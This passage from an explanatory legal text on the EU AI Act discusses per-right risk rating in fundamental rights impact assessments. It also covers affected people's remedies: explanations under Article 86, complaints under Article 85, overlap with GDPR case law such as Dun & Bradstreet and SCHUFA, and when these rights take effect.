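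### Rating each right separately

An office also needs a way to decide which risks are serious. Mantelero has developed a method that assesses each affected right separately. The assessor estimates likelihood from how probable the harm is and how many people are exposed to it, and severity from how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to undo. The assessor then combines the two into a level of risk for that right.

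*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for EU-funded researchers, contains a version of the method. This version uses four levels and does not assign numerical scores or average across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). The guide comes from the Commission's research department but is not official EU guidance, and deployers do not have to follow it.

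The ban on averaging prevents a low risk to one right from hiding a very high risk to another. In the benefits example, the risk to privacy might be low, because the office already holds the data, while the risk to people's right to social assistance is very high. An average would make the system look moderately risky, even though good data security does not make up for losing the money needed to pay rent.

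The ratings are still the office's own judgements, and two honest offices could rate the same system differently. Article 27 sets no threshold above which the office must stop, and the method does not add one. But the method does require the office to commit to an answer on each right, which an outsider can then dispute.

Tools for the assessment already exist. In October 2026 Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT, released a free program for deployers that rates four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026). The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in one form, which is 64 pages long when blank.

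### Paperwork or duplication

That length helps explain why some critics fear that the assessment will become a form that changes nothing, while others think it repeats work that organisations already do.

The FRA's 2025 interviews on AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits provide some evidence for the first complaint. The FRA asked providers and deployers how they identified and dealt with risks to people's rights. They tended to think first of data protection, and often of discrimination, but few had a systematic way to consider other rights. Many relied on human oversight as a safeguard.

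The interviews cannot show how common these habits are, or how people will behave once they have a template. Organisations that agree to discuss their AI with a rights agency are probably more careful than most.

The interviews also weaken the second complaint, that a FRIA adds little to a DPIA, because the FRA found that many organisations were not examining the full range of rights in their DPIAs. Where the two assessments overlap, deployers can now reuse the text. A better version of the complaint is that lawmakers could have extended the DPIA instead, since it already comes with a duty to reduce risks and a regulator to consult. That might well have produced a stronger safeguard than Article 27.

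The complaint about paperwork is harder to answer, because the office can complete every part of the form and change nothing. Defenders can reply that if the office records in 2028 that its software may wrongly flag seasonal workers, it will struggle to claim in 2030 that nobody could have known. But this helps only if someone outside the office can read the record.

Another reply is that Article 27 sets a minimum, and that member states may demand more of their own public bodies. A government could tell its benefits office to consult claimants, publish the whole assessment and abandon any system whose risks it cannot reduce. Under recital 1 of the Act, however, member states may not restrict the use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it. A ban on certain software in public offices might conflict with this, but requiring a state's own officials to consult people and publish their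 reasoning looks much safer, because providers could still sell the same product to anyone.

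## How affected people can complain or get an explanation

A deployer's impact assessment covers groups of people, but someone whose benefits stop or whose job application fails wants to know whether software counted against them and what they can do about it. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required organisations to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot or when a system was reading their emotions. But people whom a high-risk system had scored or ranked would have had no right under the proposal to demand an explanation or make a complaint.

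This gap came from the product safety model. A buyer can take a faulty toaster back to the shop, but a rejected job applicant did not buy the recruitment software and has no contract with the company that made it.

### Parliament's articles on redress

In June 2023 Parliament added a chapter on remedies to the bill. The text, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, has four articles for affected people:

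- Article 68a let people complain, alone or in groups, to a national authority about an AI system "relating to" them. The authority had to tell them about progress and the outcome.
- Article 68b let them take the authority to court over a binding decision, or if it ignored their complaint or left them without news for three months.
- Article 68c let them ask the deployer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output.
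- Article 68d brought the AI Act under the EU directive on collective actions, which lets approved bodies such as consumer associations sue companies on behalf of many consumers.

The first two articles come almost entirely from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The drafters left in the GDPR's term "data subject" and a reference to a court remedy under "Article 78", the GDPR's number for that provision rather than the AI Act's.

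The table compares Parliament's text with the S&D and Green amendments of June 2022, which are on Parltrack, and with the final Act.

| | S&D and Green amendments | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to an authority | Greens: right to be heard, first response in three months, decision in six | Authority reports progress and outcome | Authority takes the complaint into account |
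| Court action against the authority | Greens: if it misses either deadline | After three months without news | No provision |
| Explanation | S&D: with every significant decision, unasked | On request | On request, with less detail |
| Compensation from the provider or deployer | Greens: for material and non-material harm | No provision | No provision |
| Help from a non-profit body | Both: it can act for a person who asks. Greens: also on its own initiative | No provision | Anyone may complain, but no right to representation |
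| Collective actions | Greens: as a way to bring complaints | Yes | Yes |

The right to an explanation is the one most clearly linked to the S&D, since Parliament's version covered much the same things as the group's amendment. It is harder to say who was responsible for the right to complain, because the two rapporteurs had included one in their draft before the Greens tabled theirs, and the GDPR was an obvious model for everybody.

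Parliament dropped the most demanding proposals before the trilogue began. The Greens had proposed an article that covered compensation and would also have let affected people ask an authority or a court to stop the use of an unlawful system. Neither part reached the June 2023 text, so the governments never had to argue against them. The trilogue did remove the right to take an authority to court.

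### Finding out that a system was involved

Suppose a woman applies in 2029 for a job at a private logistics company. The company uses recruitment software that first went on sale in 2028. The software ranks her 212th out of 400 applicants, and the company rejects her. She suspects that the software marked her down for the four years she spent at home with her children. As an ordinary private employer, the company did not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment.

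Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. It does not specify when or how, so a line in a privacy notice that the person clicked past might be enough. The notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but this appears only in recital 93, not in the article itself.

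Critics of the Act's remedies object that people cannot contest what they do not know about. The duty to inform people in Article 26(11) only partly solves this. If an employer fails to tell a job applicant that it is using a high-risk system, she has no easy way to find out, because private employers do not have to register their use in the EU database. If the provider has declared the system exempt under Article 6(3), Article 26(11) does not require anyone to tell her. For police systems, a separate directive lets member states delay or withhold information to protect an investigation.

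The applicant can overcome some of these obstacles by asking the company for her data under the GDPR. The company must then tell her whether its decision was purely automated.

### The conditions for an explanation

Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" if her case meets several conditions.

The system must be one of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, other than those used in critical infrastructure. Recruitment software that ranks applicants qualifies, for example. Parliament's version covered every high-risk system, including AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

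The deployer must have based a decision on the system's output. The article applies even if a human was involved, which is its main advantage. But recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, and the company could argue that its manager treated the ranking as one factor among several. The applicant would also have a problem if an agency ran the software and the company chose from the agency's shortlist. The agency could say that it made no decision, and the company could say that it did not use the system. Her best answer would be that the agency made a decision when it left her off the shortlist.

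The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. This wording comes from the GDPR. Recital 71 of that law gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so losing the chance of a job should count.

Finally, she must consider that the effect harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The test is generous because she does not have to prove discrimination first, and a plausible worry about equal treatment should be enough. Parliament would also have accepted harm to a person's "socio-economic well-being", so people with financial complaints would not have had to present them as rights complaints.

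If she meets the conditions, the company must explain the role of the system in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. Parliament's text would have required the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. A useful answer would tell her that the software ranked her 212th, largely because of the gap in her employment, and that the manager did not look past the top 40. A company could try to say much less, for instance that it considered her experience and used AI to support the process.

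Other EU or national laws can restrict the right. Parliament wanted such restrictions to be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, but the final Act only requires them to comply with EU law. The change probably matters little, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already imposes a similar test.

Article 86(3) is more important. It applies the right to an explanation only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it. Parliament's version would have made the right cumulative with GDPR rights, and an anonymous guide for deployers, agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, wrongly describes the final Act that way.

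### What data protection law already provides

The size of those gaps depends largely on a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, nevertheless decided that the agency had told her enough, so she went to court again.

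More than five years after that first decision, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For the job applicant, that would mean learning where she would have ranked without the four-year gap.

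The judges also limited companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as the Austrian law generally did.

This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the court has read that condition broadly. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a ranking of job applicants.

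| What the manager does | GDPR explanation | Article 86 explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the top 40 applications | Yes, nobody considered hers | Adds little |
| Reads them all but nearly always follows the ranking | Possibly, by analogy with SCHUFA | Yes, where the GDPR does not apply |
| Reads them all and treats the ranking as one factor | No | Uncertain, because of "mainly" in recital 171 |

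Article 86 is most useful when a human really took part in the decision but the software still shaped it. Few decisions may fit that description. If courts apply SCHUFA widely and also read "mainly" strictly, the GDPR will already cover most of the decisions that Article 86 was meant to reach. Even then, Article 86 could help explain the human's role, because the GDPR explanation concerns how the software used a person's data, and that person may also want to know what the human decision-maker did with the result.

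Neither right entitles her to the job, and Article 86 does not entitle her to have her application reconsidered. The GDPR does let people contest a decision and ask for human intervention, but again only if the decision was solely automated.

### What a complaint can achieve

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. Parliament's text was narrower and required the system to relate to the person complaining. Under Article 85, a trade union could complain about the logistics company without first finding a rejected applicant. This partly achieves what the S&D and the Greens wanted for non-profit bodies.

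The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 does not oblige it to investigate, report back or reach a decision. Under this wording, which is close to the governments' version of December 2022, a complaint serves as a tip-off about a product. An authority with few staff might reasonably prefer this, since it could concentrate on the most dangerous systems instead of answering every complaint.

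The usual reply to critics, also found in recital 170, is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. This is partly true for the applicant. She can complain to the data protection authority, which must tell her the outcome, and she can sue the authority if she hears nothing for three months. She can also sue the company for indirect sex discrimination, because a penalty for career breaks is likely to disadvantage more women than men.

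She would have difficulty getting evidence. In the 2012 Meister case, the Court of Justice held that EU equality law does not entitle a rejected applicant to know whether the employer hired someone else, although a national court may take the employer's refusal to answer into account. An explanation under Article 86 could supply the missing information. The new right therefore works best alongside the old remedies, and the reply is weaker if the company refuses to explain.

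The reply also fails when the company has broken only the AI Act, for instance by having an untrained person oversee the software, which data protection and equality law might not cover. If the company refuses her an explanation, she could ask a national court to order one, but few people would pay a lawyer for that. The Act's list of fines omits Article 86, as it does the duty to do an impact assessment, but includes the duty to inform her under Article 26(11). In 2022 the Commission proposed separate liability rules that would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk systems, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw them.

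Collective actions under Article 110 would not help her much either. They protect consumers against traders, and a job applicant is probably not a consumer for this purpose. A benefits claimant has a similar problem, because a welfare office is not normally a trader. Collective actions would most clearly help customers of banks and insurers, who could join one over a scoring system that breaks the Act.

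### When these rights start

The Digital Omnibus delayed only some of these rights. The duty to tell people about a system is in the delayed part of the Act and starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council made the article on collective actions apply from 27 July 2026. They left Articles 85 and 86 unchanged. These articles are outside the delayed part, so they apply from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

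People can therefore already complain about breaches of rules that are in force, such as the bans on certain AI practices, but they may have trouble finding the right office. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had given the Commission a final national contact point for the Act in the summer of 2026, and three more countries were listed provisionally.

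The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear. Formally, it is 2 August 2026, as the guide from agentliability-eu.pages.dev says. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those delayed until December 2027. On that view, the right does not yet apply to any system.

Nobody can yet insist on an explanation under Article 86, though no court has ruled on the point. This holds even if a court can identify high-risk systems from the list in Annex III without the classification rules, because every such system now in use would fall under the exemption for existing systems in the amended Article 111.

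The same exemption will limit the right after 2027. The logistics company in the example must give an explanation because its software first went on sale in 2028. A competitor using an unchanged product from 2027 might never have to give one, and someone who applied to both companies would have no obvious way to tell which one had to explain its decision.
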